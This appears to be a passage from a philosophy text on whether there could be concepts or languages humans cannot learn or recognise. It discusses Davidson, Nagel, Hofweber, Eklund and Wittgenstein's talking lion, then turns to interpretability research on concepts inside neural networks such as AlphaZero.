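Kuhn and Davidson still disagree about what a mismatch means. Kuhn thinks a vocabulary determines which beliefs a person can have, so someone without the phlogiston vocabulary cannot consider what Priestley believed. Davidson thinks the evidence can be described in several ways, and nothing compels us to describe it as a difference in concepts. The invented case of "drenn" favours Kuhn, since the interpreter's best theory is that she could not have had certain beliefs before she learned the word. But she did learn it, and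 modern readers learned the words in Kuhn's historical examples too, so these cases are evidence only about concepts that people can acquire.

Davidson's revised claim about the rudiments goes further than anything his critics had asserted, because it covers every possible speaker. It would be false if any creature's language had no way to talk about persisting objects or causes. Neither Kuhn's examples nor Rescher's come close to describing such a language, and Rescher's remark that any science needs conceptions of space, time and process supports Davidson's claim. But an argument from what interpreters must assume can show only what the creatures we can interpret have in common. The appeal to borrowing has the same limit, because a borrowed word becomes a translation only if somebody learns to use it. If no human could learn "drenn", adding it to English would only give us a new sound.

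## Could there be thoughts that no human is able to have?

The case for claim 3, that there could be a language no human can learn, has to rest on general arguments, because people learned the concepts in all the historical examples. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel defended this possibility in chapter 6 of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), partly in answer to Davidson.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

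Some people never get past the mental level of a nine-year-old. They can talk about many things but cannot understand Maxwell's equations or general relativity. Nagel asks us to imagine a whole species like this. We could translate everything they said into a part of English. If they were the only thinkers anywhere, gravity would still bend light on their planet, although none of them could form the ideas that would explain why.

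Suppose one of Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds takes up philosophy and argues, much as Davidson did, that it makes no sense to suppose anything exists that they could not conceive. None of them could give a counterexample, but he would be wrong. Nagel argues that there could likewise be beings who understand things about the world that we cannot conceive, just as we understand things the nine-year-olds cannot. He adds that there would be things we could not conceive even if no such beings existed.

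Nagel therefore only has to deny that we have a special guarantee that no mind could conceive of more than ours can. He doesn't have to produce an inconceivable fact. He answers the objection that he cannot know what he is talking about by arguing that every concept brings with it the idea of what it does not apply to. We understand "things we can conceive of", so we also understand "things we cannot conceive of", unless someone finds a contradiction in the phrase.

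McGinn, in *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, denies that we can form the idea of a conceptual scheme alien to us. He argues that to think about someone's concept of red, we need the concept of red ourselves. If we have the concepts that make up a scheme, it is not alien to us. If we lack them, we can only point at the alien and say "his conceptual scheme", without knowing what we mean. McGinn grants that beings with alien schemes may exist, and disputes only that we can understand the suggestion. But we can also describe a concept as one "that some thinker has and no human could acquire", and we can understand this description without having the concept, just as someone who knows no chemistry can understand the phrase "a word that only chemists understand".

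A more serious difficulty is that the nine-year-olds may fail either because they lack time and memory or because they cannot form the concepts. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, gives the example of the exact distance between every two grains of sand on earth. We can state the distance between any two grains, but there are about 10²⁴ grains, so life is too short to think or state the whole fact. Hofweber calls a fact "completely ineffable" only if we could not represent it even with unlimited time and memory. If the nine-year-olds could reach relativity given ten thousand years and plenty of paper, they would be slow, but relativity would not be beyond their concepts. Nagel can stipulate that extra time would not help, but he then assumes that a creature could have a language much like ours and still be unable to form certain concepts, which an opponent may doubt.

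### What a defender of Davidson can say

A defender of Davidson can accept nearly all of Nagel's story. We can translate the nine-year-olds' language, and we naturally imagine that the higher beings would understand us. They would interpret us by finding us mostly right about rivers, meals and the weather. So the story contains no wholly untranslatable language and fits Davidson's later view that only the rudiments of every language must be translatable.

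If we accept this reply, we can no longer infer from Davidson's conclusion how much we might be missing. In Nagel's story, we can translate everything the nine-year-olds say into English, but they cannot translate everything we say into their language. Two species could share all the rudiments while one had a physics that the other could never learn. Davidson's concession about physics concerned children, who can learn it as they grow up.

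A bolder defender of Davidson could say that the nine-year-old philosopher is right, because his words "truth" and "language" apply only to what his people can understand. But then Davidson's words may apply only to what we can understand. If so, his claim that every language translates into ours would be true, but it would not rule out Nagel's higher beings, whose thoughts we could not understand.

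### Minds that are closed to a concept

McGinn gave this kind of limit its best-known name, cognitive closure, in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp the property or understand the theory. Closure varies between types of mind, so a rat's mind may be closed to something a monkey can grasp, and a monkey's mind to something we can grasp. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor had discussed the same idea in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) under the name "epistemic boundedness". A mind is epistemically bounded if its organisation puts significant limits on what it can believe. Fodor thought that any theory that gives the mind a definite structure implies some such limits.

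McGinn's example is consciousness. He believes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness and that we are closed to that property. Introspection acquaints us with consciousness but not with the brain, and we perceive the brain only as a thing in space. McGinn thinks that any concept we reach by extending what we perceive will also be spatial. A mind of another type might find the property quite ordinary.

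The argument's weak point is its premise about how people form concepts, because physicists have formed concepts, such as quantum spin, that are far from anything they perceive. Hofweber also notes that McGinn may be describing a limit on what we can understand rather than on what we can represent. After all, McGinn can refer to "the property that explains consciousness" and discuss it for many pages.

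Failing to solve a problem is poor evidence that humans are cognitively closed to its solution, since the problem may just be very hard, as Fermat's last theorem was. Hofweber suggests that a better test is whether a creature that had mastered our language could communicate a truth to us if it tried as hard as possible.

We can apply this test to the invented Plutonian word "drenn", which the interpreter learned to use in two years. Suppose instead that after thirty years she still did little better than guessing, as did other human visitors and human children raised on Pluto, while Plutonian children mastered the word by the age of six. Suppose also that Plutonians who had never met agreed about which new rivers were drenn, and that those rivers flooded much more often than others. We would then have good evidence that the word picks out something real, and some evidence that no human could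 learn it.

We would first have to rule out a difference in the senses. If Plutonians have a word for a mineral they can smell in water, a chemist with the right instrument could use the word as well as they do. We could recognise a particular difference in concepts only if we understood most of the language, so such evidence can support claim 3 only for part of a language.

### More facts than sentences

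Rescher argues that some facts go unstated in any language, for reasons that have nothing to do with human psychology. He takes inspiration from a 1693 tract in which Leibniz tried to calculate how many truths human beings could ever write down. A written sentence is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. We could list all the strings with one symbol, then all those with two, and so on, and every English sentence would have a numbered place in the list. So there are no more sentences than whole numbers, and mathematicians call such a collection countable.

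Facts are not countable. Hofweber illustrates this with the real numbers, which are the numbers with a finite or infinite decimal expansion. For every real number, there is the fact that it is a real number. Georg Cantor, the German founder of set theory, proved that nobody can list all the real numbers, so there are more of these facts than sentences.

Rescher, adapting an argument by the philosopher Patrick Grim, goes further:

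1. Suppose that all the facts form a set.
2. Cantor proved that any set has more subsets than members, so there are more collections of facts than there are facts.
3. But for each collection there is a separate fact about it, for example that it is the very collection it is.
4. So there are at least as many facts as collections, which contradicts step 2.

Rescher concludes that there are too many facts even to form a set. He compares this to musical chairs, where any one child can find a seat but not all of them can at once.

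The argument does not support the view that some thoughts are closed to human beings. Rescher says that it holds for "any other sort of finite mind as well", and the Plutonians' sentences are also countable. Every step would still hold if English and Plutonian were perfectly translatable into each other and left exactly the same facts unstated.

The argument also does not identify a kind of fact for which we lack the concepts. We do not have a name for every real number, but we know what a real number is. Hofweber therefore proposes that we ignore limits on which objects we can refer to, since another speaker could always give us a name, as earlier speakers gave us the name "Socrates". If we do, the phrase "is a real number" covers all the facts in the illustration. Rescher also counts an infinite collection of facts as a single fact, which no finite sentence can spell out. But if we can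 state each member of the collection, the only obstacle to stating the whole is the one we had with the sand.

### Integers among the fractions

Hofweber has better reasons to expect that there are facts we cannot represent. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece, and we can imagine creatures whose minds exceed ours as ours exceed the bee's. Our minds developed to deal with stable, medium-sized objects, including food and dangers. It would be surprising if such minds could represent all of reality, and we would want an explanation if they could.

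Hofweber thinks that if there are thoughts humans cannot have, they most likely have a structure that ours lack. We usually represent the world by saying that an object has a property, but "The bridge fell because the bolts rusted" does not have that form. It joins two sentences with "because". We happen to have this word, but he sees no reason to assume that we have every structure that a fact might require.

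If there are many such facts, it is odd that we never run into them. Scientists don't come across things that they cannot describe at all. Hofweber explains this with an analogy. Imagine that the whole numbers, positive and negative, could think, but only in terms of themselves and of addition, subtraction and multiplication. These operations would always give them a whole number, so they could state the answer to every question they could ask. They would naturally conclude that no other numbers existed, although there are infinitely many fractions between any two of them. If they acquired division, or even just the number ½, they could reach many of these fractions.

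Our own concepts may be closed in the same way. When we can represent an event, we can generally represent its cause, and when we can represent a fact, we can generally represent its explanation. Hofweber calls this the sub-algebra hypothesis, after the mathematical term for a smaller system that is complete in itself but lies within a larger one. The hypothesis gives us reason to be cautious about claims such as "everything is material", but not to doubt what we say about sandwiches or the colour of the sky. In *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, Hofweber (2018) therefore recommends humility in metaphysics but not in ordinary inquiry.

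The hypothesis is coherent, but our experience would be the same if there were no such facts, so only the general arguments can support it. Unlike Hofweber's whole numbers, people also acquire new operations. Simons (2021), in *A Philosophy of First Contact*, cites the historian Friedrich Steinle on the early study of electromagnetism. After the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted announced his discovery in 1820, researchers lacked the language to state their results even in fairly general terms, and they developed the concepts they needed over the following decades. The analogy holds only if this process has a limit, and Nagel and his opponents disagree about whether it does.

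### What "everything" covers

Hofweber has also argued for the opposite answer. He points out that the arguments for inexpressible facts depend on the assumption that facts are things that exist whether or not anyone represents them. This assumption comes from a theory that in sentences such as "Ann said that it is raining", the words "that it is raining" name an object, a proposition. On the rival theory, which he calls internalism, these words specify what Ann said without naming anything.

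Internalists then have to explain why it follows that Ann said something. Hofweber's explanation starts from a child who wants a unicorn. It follows that she wants something, although there are no unicorns. So "something" does not always pick out an object. Sometimes it sums up a long string of alternatives: she wants a unicorn, or a pony, or a bicycle, and so on through the phrases of our language. "Everything" can similarly sum up a long conjunction.

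On the internalist reading, the claim that we can express every fact amounts to saying that we can express that snow is white, that we can express that grass is green, and so on through every sentence of our language. Each part is obviously true, so the whole is true. No creatures could then represent more facts than we do, although they could have better technology. Hofweber observes that this resembles Davidson's conclusion, but he argues for it from what we do when we talk about propositions rather than from Davidson's theory of meaning.

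Hofweber considers the evidence for internalism good but not conclusive, and he knows its opponents will find the result extreme. One consequence is a kind of idealism, since the range of facts would not be independent of us. Hofweber (2018) defines strong idealism as the thesis that human minds in particular have a central place in reality, and says it should seem even more absurd than ordinary idealism.

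Nagel's nine-year-olds also raise a problem for this position. Suppose one of them is an internalist and finds one of our physics textbooks. He reasons that if the book had any content, his people could think it, so it has none. He is wrong, because the book is about gravity. If the internalist replies that the nine-year-old's word "content" covers only what his people can think, then the nine-year-old's statement is true but leaves out most of physics. Our own statement that we can express everything might be true only in this restricted sense.

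### Languages with a different structure

Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, asks what a language would have to be like to go beyond ours in structure. In *Three Kinds of Alienness*, Eklund (2024) calls one language alien relative to another if it has additional kinds of resources, such as new categories of expression or new ways of combining them, rather than just different words.

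A strange grammar doesn't make a language alien either. In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund recalls a language invented by the writer Jorge Luis Borges, which has no noun for the moon, only a verb like "to moon". Its speakers report that the moon rose above the river by saying "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". This is odd, but we can understand it because we know what verbs are. *Alien Structure* (Mahant 2025), a review of Eklund's book of the same name, describes a more extreme case, a "flat" language in which all expressions belong to a single type and speakers put them in a row, as in "αβγ". We could paraphrase this as "α, β and γ stand in a certain relation", so it may say something familiar in an unfamiliar way. Eklund does not accept that a paraphrase settles the question, but he agrees that an unusual grammar isn't enough.

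The difference must lie in what the sentences represent. For example, the aliens' names might not refer to objects but stand in some other relation to the world that our names never have. Eklund's main argument that such languages are possible is that it would be a miracle if all possible languages were among the familiar ones. Mahant wonders how anyone could recognize such a language, since we can observe sounds and grammar but not content. If a flat language can express familiar things, then creatures who speak perfectly grammatical English might be expressing alien things.

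Even if Eklund is right, it does not follow that any of these languages is beyond human learners. His book opens with an explorer who meets people whose language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives. She teaches them her own language, and they find it incredible that reality could contain what her sentences need in order to be true. They have apparently understood those sentences well enough to be astonished by them, even though the difference in structure is as large as Eklund can make it.

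### Recognising a mind we cannot interpret

This leaves claim 4, that there could be a language no human could even recognise as one. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem wrote several books in which people meet an alien intelligence and fail to understand it. A character in *His Master's Voice* speaks of "the myth of our cognitive universality", our assumption that we are ready to understand whatever arrives from the stars. Simons contrasts Lem with novelists who avoid the problem by having the aliens communicate through English, telepathy or prime numbers.

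The novels differ in how much reason the humans have to think they have met a mind. In *His Master's Voice*, scientists make no progress on a signal from space and cannot settle whether it was ever a message. In *Fiasco*, the humans know they are dealing with someone because the aliens respond to them and eventually allow an ambassador to land. But by then the two sides have understood each other well enough to arrange a visit, though the ambassador does not recognise the aliens' bodies, which look like termite mounds, until it is too late. Together, the cases favour Davidson's suspicion that our evidence of a mind improves only as we begin to interpret it.

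*Solaris* is a harder case for Davidson. An ocean that covers a whole planet rebuilds the instruments that scientists lower into it, and never reacts to the same stimulus in the same way twice. This might be chemistry, but the ocean also sends each scientist a living copy of someone from his own memory. It would be hard to explain this without supposing that the ocean has somehow detected what matters to these particular men, yet they cannot tell whether the visitors are a gift, an experiment or a punishment. They have good evidence of something like intelligence but almost no idea what it thinks. A Davidsonian could fairly say that the scientists have begun to interpret the ocean, since they credit it with knowing about their memories, but they have attributed only that one belief to it and translated no sentences.

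Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022), in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans*, imagine aliens who are more intelligent than we are but see us roughly as we see fish, as animals with no intelligence. These aliens do not recognise our equations and radio signals as the work of intelligent beings. The paper offers little evidence that such aliens are likely, but if they existed, English would still be a language even though they could find no sign of it. Anyone who accepts this has to explain why our own failure to detect a language should count for more than theirs.

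Simons thinks Lem is too pessimistic in treating contact as doomed. He argues that people have to work out which questions to ask before they can look for answers, and that nobody can know in advance whether they will succeed. The early researchers on electromagnetism succeeded, but they were not studying something with aims of its own. The scientists on *Solaris* would not understand the ocean even if it spoke to them in Polish, because they have no idea what it is trying to do.

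## What did Wittgenstein mean by a lion we could not understand?

Wittgenstein had already made a similar claim about a lion: "Wenn ein Löwe sprechen könnte, wir könnten ihn nicht verstehn." Elizabeth Anscombe, his former student, translated this as "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Her translation appeared beside the German in *Philosophical Investigations* in 1953, two years after his death. Peter Hacker and Joachim Schulte changed it to "If a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it" in the fourth edition (2009).

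In the remarks around his sentence about the lion, Wittgenstein discusses people whose language we already know. Taken by itself, the sentence sounds like claim 3, that there could be a language no human being could learn.

### The remarks that lead up to the lion

Anscombe and her co-editor, Rush Rhees, printed the sentence in section xi of what they called Part II of the book. Hacker and Schulte renamed that part "Philosophy of Psychology – A Fragment" and numbered its remarks, so scholars now cite the lion remark as PPF 327. Most of the fragment comes from manuscripts that Wittgenstein wrote between October 1948 and the spring of 1949. Hacker and Schulte warn that it was work in progress and that Wittgenstein would probably have changed much of it.

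In these pages Wittgenstein asks whether other people's thoughts and feelings are hidden from us. He describes a game in which one player does a jigsaw puzzle and another, who can't see her, guesses her thoughts, such as "Now where is this bit?" or "The sky is always the hardest part". The guesses can be right even if the first player has said nothing to herself, aloud or silently, so someone can guess a thought correctly without detecting any silent inner speech.

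Someone then objects that what is internal is hidden from us. Wittgenstein answers that the future is hidden too, but an astronomer calculating an eclipse doesn't think of it that way. In PPF 324 he says that if he saw someone writhing in pain with an evident cause, he would not think that the person's feelings were nonetheless hidden from him.

PPF 325 is about the opposite experience, in which one human being can be a complete enigma to another. We learn this when we visit a country whose traditions are entirely strange to us, even if we have mastered its language. "We can't find our feet with them," Wittgenstein writes, adding in brackets that this is not because we don't know what they are saying to themselves. In PPF 326, just before the remark about the lion, he considers the sentence "I can't know what is going on in him" and calls it "above all, a picture". It expresses a conviction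 forcefully but gives no reasons for it.

The traveller in PPF 325 can easily translate a wedding toast or a market trader's joke into English and still have no idea why everyone is weeping or laughing. If the lion is a more extreme version of the people she meets, Wittgenstein's remark about it describes a failure of understanding that remains even after successful translation.

### What commentators have made of it

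Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, counts Wittgenstein's remark about the lion among his most quoted and least understood, and calls its reception "incredibly muddled". He quotes a typical complaint, that lions do communicate and that Wittgenstein might have known this if he had "gotten off his couch" and watched some animals. Such critics take him to be making an empirical claim that members of different species cannot communicate, which would be false, since most people understand what a roaring lion wants of them. Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, replies that Wittgenstein had no particular interest in lions, and that anyone who finds them perfectly intelligible should think of a stranger animal.

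Other commentators connect the remark with Wittgenstein's phrase "form of life", meaning the shared activities and reactions within which words have their use. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argued that a lion's natural behaviour is too far from ours for any of its noises to count as speech. On their view, the talking lion of a fairy tale is really a human in the shape of a lion. Hans-Johann Glock proposed a weaker reading, close to claim 3. If lions had a language of complex growls and roars, we could never learn it, because their behaviour is so alien to us.

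Schroeder rejects both proposals. Someone who says "If I were you, I would stop smoking" is not making a point about whether one person could be another. Similarly, "we wouldn't be able to understand it" would be a strange way for Wittgenstein to say that a talking lion is impossible. Against Glock, Schroeder points out that the German pronoun *ihn* stands for the lion, and that Wittgenstein could have written "its language" if he had meant the language. He also cites section 207 of the *Investigations*, where Wittgenstein holds that we could not call noises a language if we could not learn to understand them.

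Schroeder's own reading relies on Wittgenstein's drafts. In one, Wittgenstein adds that the lion becomes an enigma to us through a certain kind of behaviour. In another, the next remark is that even if someone expressed everything "within him", we wouldn't necessarily understand him. Schroeder concludes that Wittgenstein's target was the idea that to understand someone is to see what is going on in his mind. If that idea were right, a lion that could talk would stop being puzzling, because it could tell us what it was thinking. But if we find it strange that a male lion kills the cubs of the male he has driven out, it would hardly help to hear him announce that he was about to do it.

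The drafts support this reading well, but the example is weaker than it looks. The lion could also tell us that the mothers will mate again sooner once their cubs are dead, which would help a great deal. Wittgenstein allowed for such cases in a passage quoted by Sandis (2015) in *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats*, where a puzzling man recites his thoughts and stops being a riddle once we see how they lead to his actions. So the draft's "we wouldn't necessarily understand him" is easier to defend than the flat "we couldn't" of the published sentence.

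Steven Burns also reads the remark as an attack on the idea that what we miss is hidden inside the lion. Bifford and Moser develop his reading in *Talking Lions* (2024). Burns compares expressing a thought to whistling a tune with the right expression. Both are skills that people learn from others, and listeners judge them by the performance. A talking lion would have learned to express itself in ways bound up with the life of other talking lions. We would lack the shared practices that normally let us follow a speaker, and Burns thinks these would take years to build. None of them would be hidden, however, just as the conventions of an unfamiliar style of music are not hidden from a player who has only the printed score.

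Bifford and Moser once told a friend about another of Wittgenstein's examples, that a dog cannot expect its master to come home the day after tomorrow. The friend replied that his dog was very clever and could be trained to do it. They contradicted him, and they all began arguing about animal psychology. Bifford and Moser think they should instead have asked what we would count as a dog's expecting something on one future day rather than another. They also read the lion remark as an invitation to compare cases of misunderstanding, not as a hypothesis for zoologists to test.

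Their reading and Schroeder's fit the surrounding remarks much better than the others do. But Burns locates the difficulty in the lions' shared practices, so he also depends on the idea of a form of life.

### Form of life

The phrase "form of life" occurs only five times in the *Investigations*. According to Boncompagni's *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life*, it was common in German at the time, and Wittgenstein first used it in 1936 to replace the word "culture". At one point he thought "way of living" was the right English translation. He never defines the phrase, but in section 23 he writes that speaking a language is part of an activity, or of a form of life, and in section 19 he connects imagining a language with imagining a form of life.

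Activities matter because, as Wittgenstein says in section 242, communication requires people to agree in their judgements as well as in their definitions. Suppose that everyone in a town accepts the same definition of a metre, but no two people get the same result when they measure a table. They would not have our practice of measuring, even though no one was mistaken about what "metre" means. Similarly, Wittgenstein notes in the fragment that mathematicians rarely quarrel over the result of a calculation. If they often did, we would not have our concept of mathematical certainty.

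The American philosopher Stanley Cavell extended this to language as a whole. We learn a word in a few situations and then have to use it in new ones, and no rulebook guarantees that we will all do this the same way. In a passage quoted in *Wittgenstein and Forms of Life* (Donatelli, 2023), Cavell says we mostly use words the same way because we share interests, feelings, a sense of humour and a sense of what is outrageous. He calls all this a "whirl of organism".

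Commentators disagree about who shares a form of life with whom, and Moyal-Sharrock (2015) sets out the two sides in *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life, Patterns of Life, and Ways of Living*. Newton Garver thought forms of life were biological, so all human beings share one and lions have another. Baker and Hacker think they are mainly cultural, so different peoples and periods have different ones. They point out that much of what comes naturally to us is the result of training. People everywhere cry out in pain, but only people with a certain schooling find it natural to go on from 1,001 to 1,002 and 1,003.

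Section 206 is the best evidence for a shared human form of life. In it, Wittgenstein imagines an explorer in a country whose language she doesn't know, and asks in what circumstances she would say that the people were giving orders, obeying them or rebelling against them. He answers that the common behaviour of mankind is the system of reference by which we interpret an unknown language. Moyal-Sharrock accepts both sides' positive claims and, following Cavell and Gertrude Conway, distinguishes the one human form of life from the many forms of human life. The ability to speak belongs to the one human form of life, while algebra and parliamentary elections belong only to some forms of human life.

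On this distinction, the traveller shares a human form of life with her hosts and has to get used to their particular version of it. She can rely on the behaviour described in section 206, while a human visiting the lion has much less to rely on. If forms of life were purely cultural, the lion would be just a very distant foreigner, or would have no form of life at all, since Baker and Hacker reserve the term for creatures with language. But the difference between the traveller and the lion's visitor is still one of degree, because lions also eat, fight, sleep and guard their young.

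### Hunger, fear and pain

The most common objection starts from these similarities. *If a lion could talk about what matters to it* (2022), a blog post, observes that when a lion roars at us, we generally know exactly what it means. If it could say more, it would presumably talk about needs that all living things share, such as food and safety. The post adds that this assumes language is built up from words for biological needs.

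The objection refutes the claim that different species cannot communicate, and it is nearly as damaging to Glock. If shared behaviour lets an explorer begin to understand a foreign language, then she could begin to understand lions in the same way, since we share some behaviour with them. A lioness who made one particular sound whenever she wanted her cubs to hide would be giving an order that we could translate. Bifford and Moser accept that we could surely come to understand the lion with enough time and effort. Baker and Hacker could reply that a lion that growls when hungry is not saying that it is hungry, and that a lion that did say so would no longer be living a lion's life.

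On Schroeder's reading, Wittgenstein can accept almost everything in the objection. He thought we could see that a person was in pain, and elsewhere in the *Investigations* he says that the idea of pain gets a foothold as soon as we look at a wriggling fly. He had no reason to deny that a lion in a trap is suffering. We can easily understand that a lion hunts because it is hungry, but that doesn't help us understand the parts of its life that have no counterpart in ours, which are what the remark is about. Still, if we understand a lion's hunger, fear and pain, we understand a good deal about it, so the published sentence is too sweeping.

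The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made a different objection in *Kinds of Minds* (1996). He thought we could understand a talking lion well, with the usual effort of translation, but that having language would make its mind so different that it could tell us almost nothing about ordinary lions.

Like Baker and Hacker, Dennett thinks that a lion that could talk would no longer be much like a lion, but he draws a different conclusion from this. Burns has an answer to the first half of Dennett's objection. Dennett seems to imagine a lion that has learned to say the sort of thing we say, whereas Burns's lion learned to talk from other lions, and its remarks would depend on practices we had never taken part in. We could translate them only after spending a long time finding out what the lions did with them.

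Dennett's second point is a bigger problem for Schroeder. Schroeder's thought experiment keeps the ordinary lion as it is and gives it a voice. If Dennett is right, ordinary lions have no ready-made thoughts waiting for words, so the experiment cannot be carried out as described. Wittgenstein would probably have welcomed this conclusion, because he also denied that speech simply voices thoughts that already exist silently. And the argument doesn't need the lion, since the traveller's hosts already talk and she still cannot find her feet with them.

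### Two kinds of agreement

Wittgenstein and Davidson both thought that we can understand a stranger only if we agree with her about a great deal. Davidson's interpreter, applying the principle of charity, looks for agreement in beliefs. Wittgenstein's explorer begins by watching for activities such as giving orders and obeying them. An order is neither true nor false, so she can recognise one without finding any shared beliefs. In section 241, Wittgenstein says that the agreement he means is in form of life, not in opinions.

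The two kinds of agreement differ, but they overlap. People who agree in their judgements of length also share many beliefs about the sizes of tables. Davidson's later idea of triangulation brings him closer to Wittgenstein, because it requires a child and her teacher to react alike to tables before the child can have any beliefs about them.

They also give different reasons for refusing to call something a language. In section 207, Wittgenstein imagines people who go about ordinary human activities while making sounds that seem to be speech. If we gag one of them, their work falls into confusion, as ours would. But we cannot learn the language, because there is no regular connection between their sounds and what they do. He concludes that there is not enough regularity to call it a language.

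Davidson's short argument had a similar conclusion, but Wittgenstein is less open to the charge of verificationism, since the regularity he finds missing from the people's behaviour would be missing whether or not anyone had tried to learn their language. He does not, however, discuss sounds whose regularities humans miss. The Plutonian infant's cries, which follow changes in a magnetic field that we cannot feel, are perfectly regular. By the standard of section 207 they could belong to a language, although a human visitor might never learn it. So Wittgenstein's reason for denying that the sounds in section 207 are a language does not rule out claim 3.

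The lion shows another difference between Wittgenstein and Davidson. For Davidson, interpretation is largely done once the interpreter has a theory that translates someone's sentences and attributes mostly sensible beliefs to them. Wittgenstein thought an interpreter could have such a theory and still not understand the speaker.

### Translating the lion without understanding it

Schroeder distinguishes several things we may mean when we say we understand why people behave as they do. We may see how an action serves their aims, be able to predict it, or be able to imagine doing the same ourselves. He illustrates the difference between prediction and the other kinds of understanding with a Monty Python sketch in which a shop assistant puts a bag over his head whenever anyone says "mattress". The assistant's colleagues know exactly what he will do and how to make him stop, but nobody understands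 him.

Wittgenstein gives the example of a man who gets angry when we see no reason for it and is unmoved by what excites us. He asks whether the essential difference is that we can't foresee the man's reactions, and suggests that after some experience we might foresee them and still be unable to follow him. The ability to follow is the kind of understanding he denies us with the lion.

Suppose that zoologists have compiled a dictionary of Lion, and a lion tells one of them about his day. In the morning he killed three cubs, because their mothers would then mate with him. He dozed beside the mothers and felt wonderfully peaceful. In the evening a heron landed on the wrong side of the waterhole, and he was furious for hours. The zoologist can translate every sentence, and the other lions confirm the story. She sees what he gained by killing the cubs, and she learns to expect trouble when herons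 are around. She still cannot imagine feeling peaceful beside the mothers or furious with the heron. The interpreter on Pluto had the reverse problem, since he could use the word "drenn" correctly but had no translation for it.

People who speak the same language fluently can also fail to understand each other. In July 1948 Wittgenstein noted that someone may feel he will never understand certain people, and gave the example of how Englishwomen seem to Europeans. A year later he wrote to the Italian economist Piero Sraffa, his friend in Cambridge, that some people can hardly make themselves understood to each other, and that to see why, one has to think of how their whole lives differ. If some people looked like elephants and others like cats or fish, he added, nobody would expect them to understand each other.

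To reconcile this pessimism with Wittgenstein's view that other minds are not hidden, Sandis distinguishes knowledge from understanding. We very often know that another person is in pain, or what she believes, and there is no general barrier to such knowledge. But to understand her as a person we may need to know a great deal about how she has lived, and we never come to understand some people.

A comparison can sometimes help us understand people whose beliefs we can already translate. Bifford and Moser recall an exchange between the philosophers Alasdair MacIntyre and Peter Winch. MacIntyre discussed a people who believe that each person carries his soul in a small piece of wood, and that anyone who loses his piece of wood must anoint himself as though for burial. MacIntyre could say what they believed, but he found the belief thoroughly incoherent. Winch suggested that he think of someone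 who loses an engagement ring that has been in the family for generations, and who feels guilt and grief well beyond the price of the ring. The comparison adds nothing to the translation, but it helps MacIntyre see how a person might come to act like that.

However, translation requires some of this kind of understanding. Wittgenstein remarks that if a man's expressions of sorrow and joy alternated with the ticking of a clock, they would not form the pattern we call sorrow or joy. The zoologist could translate the lion's word as "furious" only because he used it when he snarled and chased things, and because his rages usually had causes she recognised, such as a rival or a stolen kill. If all his rages had been like the one about the heron, she would have had no good reason to translate the word that way.

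## Do AI systems hold concepts that people lack?

Rescher's aliens, the Plutonians and the talking lion are imaginary, so nobody can check what they think. But researchers can record everything that happens inside an artificial neural network and run it again as often as they like. Some networks outperform every human at a particular task, which suggests they may rely on something people have missed. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it.

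Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, picture what people know and what a machine knows as two overlapping circles. Most research on the internals of neural networks looks for human concepts in the overlap. Schut and colleagues wanted to know what only the machine knows.

The four claims in the first section are about languages, and a program that plays Go or chess has no language. But each claim has a version for a single concept. People may have no word for the concept (claim 1), or they may be able to learn it from examples but not state it in existing words (claim 2). Perhaps no human could learn it (claim 3) or even detect it (claim 4). Philosophers dispute whether anything inside a network has meaning in the way words do, but researchers can test much of what these versions claim without settling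 that question.

### What counts as a concept in a neural network

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so that the further a point lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. They use the term "feature" for such a direction, or for any other pattern of activity that they treat as one of the network's concepts. Schut and colleagues admit that the assumption about directions is strong. They adopt it because it has helped researchers find a wide range of concepts, and they accept that they may miss concepts that a network encodes differently.

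One way to find features, called probing, is to start from a human concept. For example, researchers collect chess positions in which a king is in danger and others in which it is safe, record the network's activations, and look for a simple formula that tells the two groups apart. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) could accurately read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although DeepMind had trained it only on games against itself. But probing finds only concepts that the researchers already have.

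A common way to look for other concepts in a network is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the first one's activations. The autoencoder has many patterns available but may use only a few at a time, so each pattern tends to specialise. Researchers don't specify in advance what the patterns should represent. Instead, they examine the inputs that activate each pattern most strongly and try to name it. The features they have named in this and other ways include a word's part of speech, the length of a line of text in characters, and the Golden Gate Bridge.

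Researchers check such a name much as the interpreter on Pluto did with her log of uses. They predict from the name which new inputs will activate the feature, and count how often they are right. A short English name works well for some features, as "river" did for "tavik", but for others, as with "drenn", no short English phrase does much better than guessing.

A feature may be hard to label briefly because it represents a concept that people lack. But the method may also have merged two unrelated patterns or split one pattern in half, or the feature may do internal bookkeeping that an engineer could describe in a long paragraph. We cannot tell from the missing label alone which of these we have found.

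A label that fits easily can also mislead. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think this name hides any differences between the network's concept and ours. They would prefer a new word, written like "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that the two concepts only overlap. Davidson would presumably ask whether the network has a different concept or has the ordinary one and makes some mistakes. As with the canals on Pluto, further cases can make one answer much more plausible than the other.

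### Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero

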